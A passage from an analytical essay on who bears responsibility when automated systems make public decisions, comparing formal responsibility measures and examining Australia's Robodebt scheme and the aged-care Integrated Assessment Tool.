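where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on that act. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each voter has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, so each has degree 1/6. Anything that was not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose the woman was refused her benefit because of a bad rule, a careless deployment and a passive reviewer, and she would have received it if any one of them had been absent. The outcome then depends on each of the three without any other change, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

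Now suppose the software contains two rules. One refuses anyone whose tax record doesn't match their form, and the other refuses anyone who has moved twice in a year. Her claim fails both, so removing either rule alone would not have helped her. Someone would have to remove the other rule first, so k is 1 and each rule has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

The degrees add up to 3 in one case and 1 in the other, and the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6. Total responsibility therefore varies from case to case, and is not a fixed amount that contributors divide among themselves. If an inquiry finds that the manager deployed the software carelessly, that alone doesn't make the official less responsible for failing to check. People often argue as if it did, for instance when they conclude that the official is not to blame because the minister "really" is.

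Compensation works differently, because the woman lost a definite amount of money and someone has to pay it. But the law doesn't always divide the payment by fault. Chockler and Halpern mention the American doctrine of joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full amount from one wrongdoer if the other can't pay. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, holds that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation.

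The scores of one half are open to dispute. Either of the two rules was enough to refuse her, so one could say that each fully caused the refusal, while the bad rule, the deployment and the reviewer each only contributed. That view would reverse the scores. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure. The measure is a good guide to which single change would have prevented the harm, but is less useful for deciding who deserves blame.

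An agency could even lower each official's degree of responsibility by requiring more signatures for an override. Suppose a refusal stands unless ten officials all vote to override it, and none does. Each has degree 1/10, because the other nine would have to change their votes before that official's vote mattered. If any one of them could have overridden the refusal alone, each would have degree 1, though all ten were equally lazy in both cases.

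The basic measure also doesn't depend on the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights. In their example, two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold 999 pounds, and it collapses. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their definition both people have a degree of responsibility of 1, with or without weights, although the paper gives the unweighted figure as 1/2. Weighting would give them 0.9 and 0.1 if either load alone would have broken the porch. It also isn't clear how anyone would assign weights to contributions as different as a cut-off and a click.

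Chockler and Halpern handle knowledge separately, through a "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. In setting A of the earlier example, about three quarters of the flagged claims are eligible. An official who knows this and refuses one unread has a degree of blame of about 0.75 for refusing an eligible person. If the agency has told officials that only one flag in a hundred is wrong, the figure is 0.01. A lawyer could reply that the official should have known better. The calculation can use the beliefs the official ought to have had, but it can't determine what those are.

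### The share of uncertainty a person adds

Douer and Meyer object that Chockler and Halpern look back at one event whose details everyone knows. Someone designing a system needs to know beforehand how much its operator will contribute on average. Their measure is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where Z is the final decision and Y is everything the machine contributed. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once an observer knows what the machine produced. Any that remains must come from the human, so the ratio runs from 0, where the machine settles everything, to 1, where its output makes no difference.

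Suppose the software recommends refusing half of all claims and paying the other half, and an official reverses 1% of its recommendations at random. The final decisions also divide evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer who has seen the recommendation can be 99% sure of the decision, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The official therefore contributes about 8% of the total. This is more than 1% because reversals are rare, so each one carries a lot of information.

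Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or not and an operator who makes the final decision. Each has separate, imperfect evidence. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the weapon is and shares its designers' goals. If the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or may only veto it, because the measure ignores time and effort.

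This operator has full authority, and deferring to a much better machine is rational rather than lazy. So a small contribution doesn't show that a reviewer was negligent, and an operator can end up further into the crumple zone when the machine improves. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They also find that the operator's share rises when operator and designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. For example, an official who minds wrongful refusals more than the supplier does has a reason to overrule even accurate software.

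The formula gives some strange results as a measure of responsibility, though. An official who reverses exactly the 1% of recommendations that are wrong scores the same 0.08 as one who reverses 1% at random. An official who tosses a coin for every claim scores 1. One who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision.

The score also depends on which cases it includes. In setting A, the reviewer clears 1,470 of 6,500 flagged claims. If the flag is treated as the software's only output, the reviewer's share is about 0.17 across all 100,000 claims. Among the flagged claims alone it is 1, because the software recommends refusing all of them, so its output is the same for those that succeed and those that fail. Both figures are correct, and an agency could quote whichever suited it.

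### When one person could have decided

Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) counts a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, that person could have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. A procedure has a responsibility gap if it can produce an outcome for which nobody is responsible in this sense.

One example is the launch of an American nuclear missile. The president must authorise it, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missile is launched, all three are responsible, since any of them could have stopped it. But if the president authorises a launch and an officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible on this definition for the failure to launch, because no one could have guaranteed a launch alone.

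Naumov and Tao prove that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure leaves no responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that however the process unfolds, at some point one person can secure either answer. That person need not be chosen by vote, and may differ depending on what happens during the process. For example, a dean who can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee is a dictator in this sense, and remains responsible for whatever the committee decides.

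One half of the theorem is easy to see. If every path has someone who could have secured either answer, that person could have prevented the answer that came out. The other half is more surprising because it rules out every other way of avoiding a gap.

An official who can freely award or refuse a flagged claim is the dictator for that claim. If an award needs both the official and a supervisor to agree, a refusal leaves a responsibility gap, unless somebody earlier, such as the manager, could have settled the matter alone. The measures can therefore disagree. If a committee of three votes unanimously to refuse, each member has degree 1/2 of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure and none on Naumov and Tao's. Chockler and Halpern's measure seems closer to the truth here, because a member who voted for a refusal they knew to be wrong bears some responsibility, even though the other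 two would have outvoted them. Naumov and Tao take the theorem to mean that anyone who wants procedures with neither gaps nor dictators must look to other forms of responsibility.

The result fails if there is a third possible answer, such as "maybe". It also changes if people lack information, as when Bob draws a straw without knowing which is short. He could have picked the other one, but he didn't know that this would help. Naumov and Tao therefore also require that a responsible person knew how to prevent the outcome. Under this requirement, having a dictator on every path who knows how to secure either answer is still enough to rule out a gap, but is no longer necessary.

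Responsibility also depends on how the outcome is described. An official whose screen hides the tax record knows that clicking "award" will prevent a refusal, but doesn't know which choice will prevent a wrong decision. So the official is responsible for the refusal but not for the error.

### Knowledge, duty and power

None of the three measures accounts for duty. Suppose the woman could have appealed and would have won, but didn't. Her appeal alone would have changed the outcome, so on Chockler and Halpern's measure her failure to appeal has degree 1, the same as the official's click, even though most people would say that the official had a duty to check and she had no duty to appeal.

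These measures also account for power unevenly. Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns the same responsibility to an official who clicked under threat of dismissal as to one who clicked freely. Douer and Meyer's gives 0 to an official who could override every case but never does, although failing to use that power may be what deserves blame. Naumov and Tao count only the power to settle an outcome alone, which a minister whose target shaped everyone else's options may not have had.

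The three measures include what a person knew only as an assumption or an addition. Douer and Meyer, for example, assume that the operator knows how good the machine is, but many officials don't. The measures are useful for checking a particular claim, such as that a reviewer made a difference, but they can't replace a judgment about what each person knew and had a duty to do.

### Who is responsible, how, and for what

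Porter and colleagues organise that judgment by putting every claim about responsibility in the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and specifying all three parts. The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. "Responsible" may be meant in a causal, role, moral or legal sense. The occurrence may be the final harm or any other part of what happened, including an omission.

They draw the results as a diagram and use a fictional collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one as an example. The method might produce the following table for the benefit refusal.

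| Actor | Occurrence | Sense of "responsible" |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | Recording one payment twice | Causal, and role if its job is to keep accurate records |
| Software | Producing a score of 74 | Causal, and role only as a task |
| Designer | Choosing 70 without testing whom it would catch | Causal, and moral if a careful designer would have tested it |
| Manager | Allowing six minutes per claim | Causal if more time would have exposed the duplicate, and moral if the manager should have known that |
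| Official | Clicking "refuse" without opening the record | Causal and role, and moral if there was a fair chance to check |
| Agency | Refusing an eligible claimant | Legal |
| Minister | Setting a target without asking how the agency would meet it | Causal if the target led to the purchase, and moral if a careful minister would have asked |

The table shows several people responsible for different things. If they had been asked only who was responsible for "the refusal", they would have argued over that one thing. Braham and van Hees call this fragmented responsibility, and distinguish it from a void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome. Thompson makes a similar point about oil spills, where it may be impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage but quite possible to name the person who skipped a safety precaution.

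The method reveals roles that nobody could perform properly. It also reveals people, often the designer, who caused much of the outcome but were never given a matching duty.

Most of the moral entries are conditional, and people will disagree about whether the conditions hold. The method can't settle those disagreements, and it assigns no weights. But it does require an accuser to say what the accused did, and it doesn't treat software as a responsible party. Gualdi and Cordella (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making*, use British visa decisions and the COMPAS risk score to argue that machine and human come to share responsibility. This is a fair description of how they jointly produce a decision. But if it means that the software takes on some of the officials' responsibility, it makes the computer a scapegoat, which is one of the barriers to accountability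 on Nissenbaum's list.

### Supply chains

In newer systems, unlike those discussed so far, the actors often cannot all see one another. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that most work on many hands describes many people within one organisation. Today, several organisations linked by flows of data often produce a result together, each controlling its own component and providing it to the others as a service.

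Suppose the benefits agency's supplier sends scanned payslips to a cloud company's AI model, which reads them and returns the figures. The supplier turns the figures into a score and passes it to the agency. If the cloud company updates its model and the new version misreads a common payslip format, the agency may refuse more claims the next day, although neither the agency nor the supplier has changed anything.

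The model runs on the cloud company's machines, and the version that misread the payslip may no longer exist. If the supplier had bought and installed the component instead, an investigator could examine the version in use. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each organisation can see of the chain. The agency can see the supplier but perhaps not the cloud company. The cloud company does not know that anyone is using its model to decide who gets housing benefit.

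One company can also fill several roles in the same chain. It might supply the model, rent computers to the supplier and host the agency's website. So a chain with many roles may have only a few powerful actors, which the phrase "many hands" tends to obscure. Cobbe and colleagues also argue that the big providers arrange these chains to keep commercial control while reducing their legal risk.

This makes it harder to hold anyone to account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a description of a model therefore isn't enough to make anyone accountable. A tribunal can question the agency, but the agency can pass on only what its supplier tells it, and the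 supplier may know little about the cloud company's model.

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even when an official makes the final decision, there are two stages to examine: how the algorithm reached its output, and what the official then did with it. She holds that responsibility for these systems lies with the providers and with the public bodies that adopt and use them. In a supply chain, the algorithmic stage may divide into four or five stages, each handled by a different company.

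Cobbe and colleagues offer no ready solution. An agency could require in its contract a list of every outside service, notice of any update and a record of which version handled each claim. A national tax authority might get those terms, but a small council probably won't, because the cloud company sells to millions of customers and offers the smaller ones a standard contract.

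## Two Australian schemes, from cabinet to the individual case

Public inquiries in Australia have examined two automated schemes at almost every level, from cabinet to the people who received the decisions. Robodebt, a measure from the 2015 budget, billed welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much home care funding an older person gets. The government removed a human check from both schemes before they reached most of the people they affected.

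### How averaging created a debt

Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. But employers report annual pay to the tax office. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used the tax figures to look for overpayments in years going back to 2010–11. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's regulator of banks and insurers, the department relied heavily on "income averaging", which meant spreading the annual figure evenly over the fortnights.

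Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. She reports everything truthfully. To keep the sums simple, assume the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight at work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
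| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit the department paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

Averaging assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Her benefit at that income would have been A$200, so the department appears to have overpaid her by A$400 in each of those 13 fortnights, and it bills her for A$5,200.

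Every record here is correct, unlike in the invented housing claim, where a tax record counted one payment twice. Auditing the data would not reveal the error, which comes entirely from the method. The method is reliable only for people who earn about the same all year. Someone with a steady wage seldom needs a benefit for half the year, so the method was least reliable for many of the people most likely to be in the agency's files.

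The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt royal commission prosecutions* (2023). The 381,000 figure excludes people who received a notice but had paid nothing.

### Robodebt from the budget to the Ombudsman

Robodebt began as a savings measure. The Department of Human Services developed it, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit law. Social Services' lawyers had advised in late 2014 that income averaging did not fit the legislation. An early brief to the minister, Scott Morrison, included a warning that the law would have to change. That warning was no longer in the proposal when it reached cabinet's budget committee in 2015, and ministers approved the scheme on the understanding that it needed no new legislation.

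A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", words that Albanese repeated as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It found that Morrison had allowed his colleagues to be misled at the cabinet stage, because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding. Stopping the scheme at this stage would have prevented the most harm, since nobody had yet received a letter.

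In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes says she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy, but was startled by everything else that had gone wrong. Hardly anyone had taken an interest in whether the scheme was legal, officials had rushed it into use, and some had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. There had also been dishonesty and collusion to keep its lack of a legal basis from coming to light.

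Department lawyers had later chances to intervene. The chief counsel at Human Services learned that the arguments for averaging were weak and carried substantial legal risk. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023) reports the commission's finding that she did not tell executives how large the risk was or that they needed independent advice, "because she knew that such advice was unwanted by them". Staff who know enough to stop a scheme can therefore fail to warn managers who have made clear which answers they want.

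Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for pay records and work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. Under the new scheme, the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch, and if it got no usable answer, the computer averaged the person's income across fortnights. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. The royal commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a report on a different welfare system, quotes that passage as a warning.

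An official who averaged income by hand would have raised the same unlawful debt, and officials had sometimes done so in earlier years. But they worked slowly, and an official who obtained payslips had no need to average. The human check had protected people partly because it made the process too expensive to apply to hundreds of thousands of them, and the purpose of the reform was to remove that expense.

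The letters shifted the work of providing proof to the recipient. Someone who received one in late 2016 about the 2010–11 tax year needed payslips more than five years old, possibly from an employer that had closed. Debt collectors contacted some people who did not pay.

By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and from 2017 some recipients won their cases at a tribunal, which held that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings. An appeal would have risked a binding judgment against the whole method. The department lost those debts but continued averaging for everyone else, and other recipients could not cite the rulings because they were unpublished. An appeal system can therefore work properly for each person who uses it without changing the policy decision made at an earlier stage.

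The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients. The report did not establish that averaging was unlawful. A later inquiry found that an official had misled the office during the investigation, but the office also had its own failings. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) lists it among the agencies that the royal commission criticised. An outside body that depends on a department for its information can end up reassuring the public about what it was supposed to check.

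The scheme ran for more than two years after that. In 2018 the head of Human Services raised doubts about its lawfulness with the chief counsel, and in 2019 a recipient's test case exposed the problem. The royal commission found that some of the department head's actions in that case were "designed to avoid public and political scrutiny of the scheme". In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages, and the Federal Court declared such a debt unlawful. A settlement worth A$1.2 billion, much of it refunds and cancelled debts, followed in 2020.

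### How far a test of intent reaches

In a sealed section of its report, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but began an inquiry in April 2025. The anti-corruption commission heard more than 40 witnesses, including all six, and published its report in March 2026.

The commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. It referred neither Withnell nor Wilson to prosecutors because the admissible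 evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the most important admissions were made during the investigation and cannot be used in a criminal court.

Both findings concern moments when someone misled the people at the next level who could have objected. If Social Services had understood in 2015 what cabinet was about to approve, it might have insisted on the warning about legislation. If the Ombudsman had received an honest answer in 2017, the scheme might have ended two years sooner.

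But the test applies to one person's state of mind during one event. The anti-corruption commission stressed that re-examining the whole scheme was not its task, and examined only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question without trying to deceive anyone. The same can be true of a lawyer who gives no advice because nobody wants it, a designer who leaves out the payslips, or a manager who pays the people who win at the tribunal and changes nothing else.

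The scheme could have happened without a single lie. Suppose the officials who wrote the submission honestly assumed that the lawyers had approved it, the lawyers assumed that Parliament would amend the law, ministers relied on the submission, and the Ombudsman relied on the department. All of them would pass a test of intent, and each person's belief might even have been reasonable on its own, but the same 381,000 people would have paid. Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and convicting any liars removes only part of it.

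A test of duty covers carelessness as well as dishonesty. The Australian Public Service Commission applied the service's code of conduct, which requires care and diligence as well as honesty. In September 2024 it reported that 12 current and former officials had broken the code a total of 97 times. It could not penalise those who had already left. The code did not cover ministers, because they are not public servants.

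Some remedies don't depend on finding anyone at fault. According to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*, the royal commission recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that senior staff at the benefits agency spend time in front-line jobs. The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations of its own because the government had already adopted the royal commission's recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies should respond to the Ombudsman. A compulsory statement about legislation would have made the missing warning obvious in 2015, whether someone had removed it on purpose or forgotten it.

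### Home care funding since November 2025

Older Australians who need help at home apply to a programme called Support at Home. An assessor visits or phones, asks many questions and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that the government department responsible maintains this process is rules-based and not artificial intelligence.

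The chain begins with the Aged Care Act 2024. Under section 65, an official called an assessment delegate approves a person for services, and under section 78 the delegate sets the funding level, which must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law explain how the algorithm applies these criteria. It considers what a person can do, how far their needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that complicate their situation. The rules spell out the first two parts but omit the equations for the compounding factors, so an applicant could not work out her own funding level from the law alone.

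Development started in 2020. A small trial in 2022 used actors as applicants and let assessors override the result, and a national trial the next year collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a firm of consulting actuaries, reviewed the data for the department. It found that assessors had seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker, and the firm thought it prudent to run such classifications for a while before they affected anyone's funding.

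The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials later told a Senate hearing the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove overrides. Yet guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results. The prohibition appeared in a new manual for 1 November, the day the programme began. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* traces the reversal to a single section of that manual. If the officials' date is right, the department's instructions conflicted with government policy for a year or more.

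Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the group had meant it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. The government deployed the tool under a different arrangement.

### An assessor who can change the answers but not the result

An assessment can take three hours for someone with complex needs. About 24% of assessments take place by phone. The assessor can type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use these notes. They go into a support plan, which the assessor writes after learning how much money the person will get.

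The delegate then makes the decision the law requires. Senator David Pocock asked what the point of a decision-maker was if that person could not change the result. An official answered that the delegate provides "a point of check and balance" by making sure the assessor has completed the tool properly. She described the human decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers accurately represent the person.

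The staff here are very nearly in the position of the reviewer who may only confirm, although they do control the input. The screen still has an override function, but staff may use it only to recommend residential care or short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. They cannot use it to move someone from home support level 3 to level 4. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with them as part of managing their contracts.

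A real person looks at the file and signs this decision, unlike a decision under one of Australia's deeming clauses, but the result is much the same for the applicant. She also cannot complain that the delegate followed a policy too rigidly, because the rules leave no discretion over the level.

Suppose a man's wife does his washing and cooking and manages his medication, and she is about to have an operation. If one of the tool's questions covers this, the assessor can answer it and the level may rise. If none does, the assessor can only put it in the notes. An assessor who cares about the outcome may then be tempted to describe the man as less capable than he is. Zouridis and colleagues saw this kind of steering in Dutch agencies. Steering helps the man, but it makes the records less accurate, and the department uses those records to revise the algorithm.

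### Who makes the errors

The department says the tool depends on what assessors put into it. In a statement quoted in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, a spokesperson emphasised assessors' clinical judgment and communication skills. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the input might be right and the output "entirely wrong".

The department's view has some merit. A hurried phone call can miss a great deal, and assessors in the 2023 trial left out tests that mattered. But the view doesn't apply to cases like the man's above, where every answer is correct. If assessors take the blame for those results too, they are in the moral crumple zone, because they are held responsible for an output they have no power to change.

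Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* attributes more of the error to the tool, which includes 11 separately validated tests. Each test has its own error rate, and the article argues that these errors compound when the tests are combined. They may, but independent errors can also partly cancel out, and only testing the whole tool would show which happens. The article's stronger point is that no studies have examined how well these integrated assessments predict the services people go on to need, and validating the tests separately doesn't establish that the funding level is right.

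Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. If nearly all of the 989 had arrived by early June, the monthly rate was roughly ten times the old one. By then the department had finalised 606 requests. It changed 132 decisions, upheld 92 and found that 102 requests had no legal standing. Applicants withdrew another 215, and the remaining 65 have no stated outcome.

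The share of reviews that succeeded depends on which cases are counted. The department changed 22% of all the decisions it finalised, but 59% of those it either changed or upheld. Earlier in the year, officials had told the Senate that 24 of 181 finalised reviews, or 13%, had ended in a different decision. None of these figures is an error rate for the tool, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good reason, and many frail people with an equally good reason never ask. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, fewer than one applicant in a hundred requested a review.

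A review also has limits. The applicant must request it in writing within 28 days of receiving the decision. If the reviewing officer must apply the same criteria as the delegate, a review can correct a wrong answer about the man's health but may not help him if the answers were right.

### The case for consistency

The government has a serious reason for wanting fewer individual judgments. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the Senate hearing that under the old system people with similar needs had received very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, between 20 and 25% of the packages assessors approved were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Unspent funds in people's packages had reached A$4 billion.

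Unless older people in those jurisdictions were much frailer, a gap that large is hard to defend, because money that one person doesn't need could go to someone on a waiting list. The unspent A$4 billion is weaker evidence, since some people may not have found a provider. The racial disparities in American judges' overrides of risk scores also give the government's case some support.

But an algorithm that misses a certain kind of need will miss it in everybody who has it, and the results will look consistent. For example, the tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of cases of motor neurone disease, which can progress very fast. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease, which corrected the problem for that one diagnosis. The government could also have kept overrides and preserved much of the consistency by requiring reasons for them and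 investigating assessors who used them unusually often.

Later in 2026 it added an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called this a sensible approach and asked for more detail on appeals. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, had by then introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the result and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment.

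### What the inquiries found

Three days after the Support at Home programme began, the Senate referred all of it to the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's inquiry, *Support at Home Program* (2025). The reporting date was eventually set at 24 November 2026. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the assessment tool, long waits and higher prices among the features that were too often speeding up older people's decline. Because the submission treats these features together, it can't show how much of the harm comes from the tool.

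The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation of the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight essential. The final report was published on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that current law gives assessors no authority to replace its decisions. The report recommends legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

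The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry. One was to give people a way to seek review, explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body that monitors and audits such systems. The Ombudsman considered that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not a black box, because outside experts could examine the equations. Both descriptions are fair, because even if a formula's owners can read it, other people can't until it is published. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce a result.

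The two sides also disagreed about testing. Liao reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department cited the 22,000 assessments from 2023 and the 200,000 from 2024–25. The Ombudsman answered that this work concerned older versions of the tool, under laws that have since changed. The Ombudsman also did not check the tool's clinical results, so it remains unknown how often people get the wrong level.

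### Who could have acted, and who answered for it

| Level | Robodebt | Integrated Assessment Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Could have asked why the need for legislation had disappeared | Removed overrides and could propose restoring them |
| Department | Could have taken outside legal advice, or stopped after losing at the tribunal | Could have tested the final version and published the equations sooner |
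| Front-line staff | Had no part in many of the early debts | Can correct the answers, but not the level |
| Person affected | Could find old payslips or appeal | Can ask for a review |
| Ombudsman | Could have pressed the question of legality in 2017 | Recommended overrides in 2026, but cannot impose them |

In both schemes, the people nearest the case had the least power to change it. Robodebt had no legal basis, so a court could end it once a case got to court. The aged care tool, however, applies rules made under an Act of Parliament. A judge might find that the department had applied them wrongly in a particular case, but could not restore overrides just because they would be fairer, so the remedy has to come from the ministers and legislators who control the rules.

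Accountability for Robodebt was slow and uneven. The money the government paid came from taxpayers. The royal commission criticised ministers and officials by name, two officials have findings of serious corruption against them, and others broke the code of conduct, but nobody has gone to prison.

No inquiry has found dishonesty behind the aged care tool, and no individual has faced a penalty. The absence of penalties may well be right, because removing overrides was a policy choice that an elected government was entitled to make, and voters and the Senate are the proper judges of it. But when senators asked who had made the choice, an official replied that it was "made by government", through the normal budget process. After an answer like this, the man with the sick wife can be angry with an institution, but he still has no person who can explain why nobody was allowed to correct his funding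 level.

### Two plans for a general law

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill to regulate automated decisions across the federal government. According to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026), agencies would have to disclose where they use automation, provide human oversight and overrides for high-risk decisions, and give people a fast right to review. Chaney objects that the aged care pathway covers only cases that are "clearly incorrect", and that nothing prevents the same problem in disability support or welfare payments. More than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but they came from her own consultations and may not be typical of Australians.

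An override would directly address the complaint about the aged care tool. It would have done less against Robodebt, because an official whose managers insist that averaging is lawful has little reason to override an average. Disclosure of the method and an early, binding ruling on its legality would have mattered more in that case. The bill is also a private member's bill, and these seldom become law.

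The government has been working on its own framework. In November 2023 it responded to the royal commission, which had recommended a new legal framework for automation in government services, and a year later the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on which safeguards the law should require. The government had still not legislated when Chaney introduced her bill. For aged care, it expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and it has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities. The independent review's report should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

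## Why general principles miss decisions made in stages

Australia is still working on a general law about automated decisions, but it already has eight AI ethics principles, which Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) list in *AI and Ethics*. Under one, people should have a timely process for challenging a system's use or output. Under another, the people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable, and human oversight should be possible.

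The aged care tool could probably satisfy both. Applicants can ask for a review, the department could name an official for each phase, and a delegate signs every decision. But this wouldn't help the man whose wife's operation fits no question on the form. The department could also argue that AI principles don't cover the tool, since it doesn't regard the tool as AI.

### What the leading texts say

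Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, notes that an online inventory kept by a German non-profit listed over 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines by April 2020. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent sets and found that their 47 principles all fitted under five headings. Four come from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The fifth, explicability, covers both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works.

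Four of the six documents explicitly included autonomy. A larger survey from the same year, by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, covered 84 documents and found responsibility in 60 and freedom or autonomy in 34.

Such counts can make the documents look more alike than they are. Of the four that Floridi and Cowls counted, the Montreal Declaration calls for AI to promote the autonomy of all human beings, and a European ethics group wants people to remain free to set their own standards. A House of Lords committee would deny AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings", which is a limit on machines. The fourth concerns who may delegate decisions.

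The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference of AI researchers and others. The institute reports that at least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles. Under one principle, humans should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Floridi and Cowls develop this into a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may delegate a decision for a good reason, such as efficacy, but must be able to take it back.

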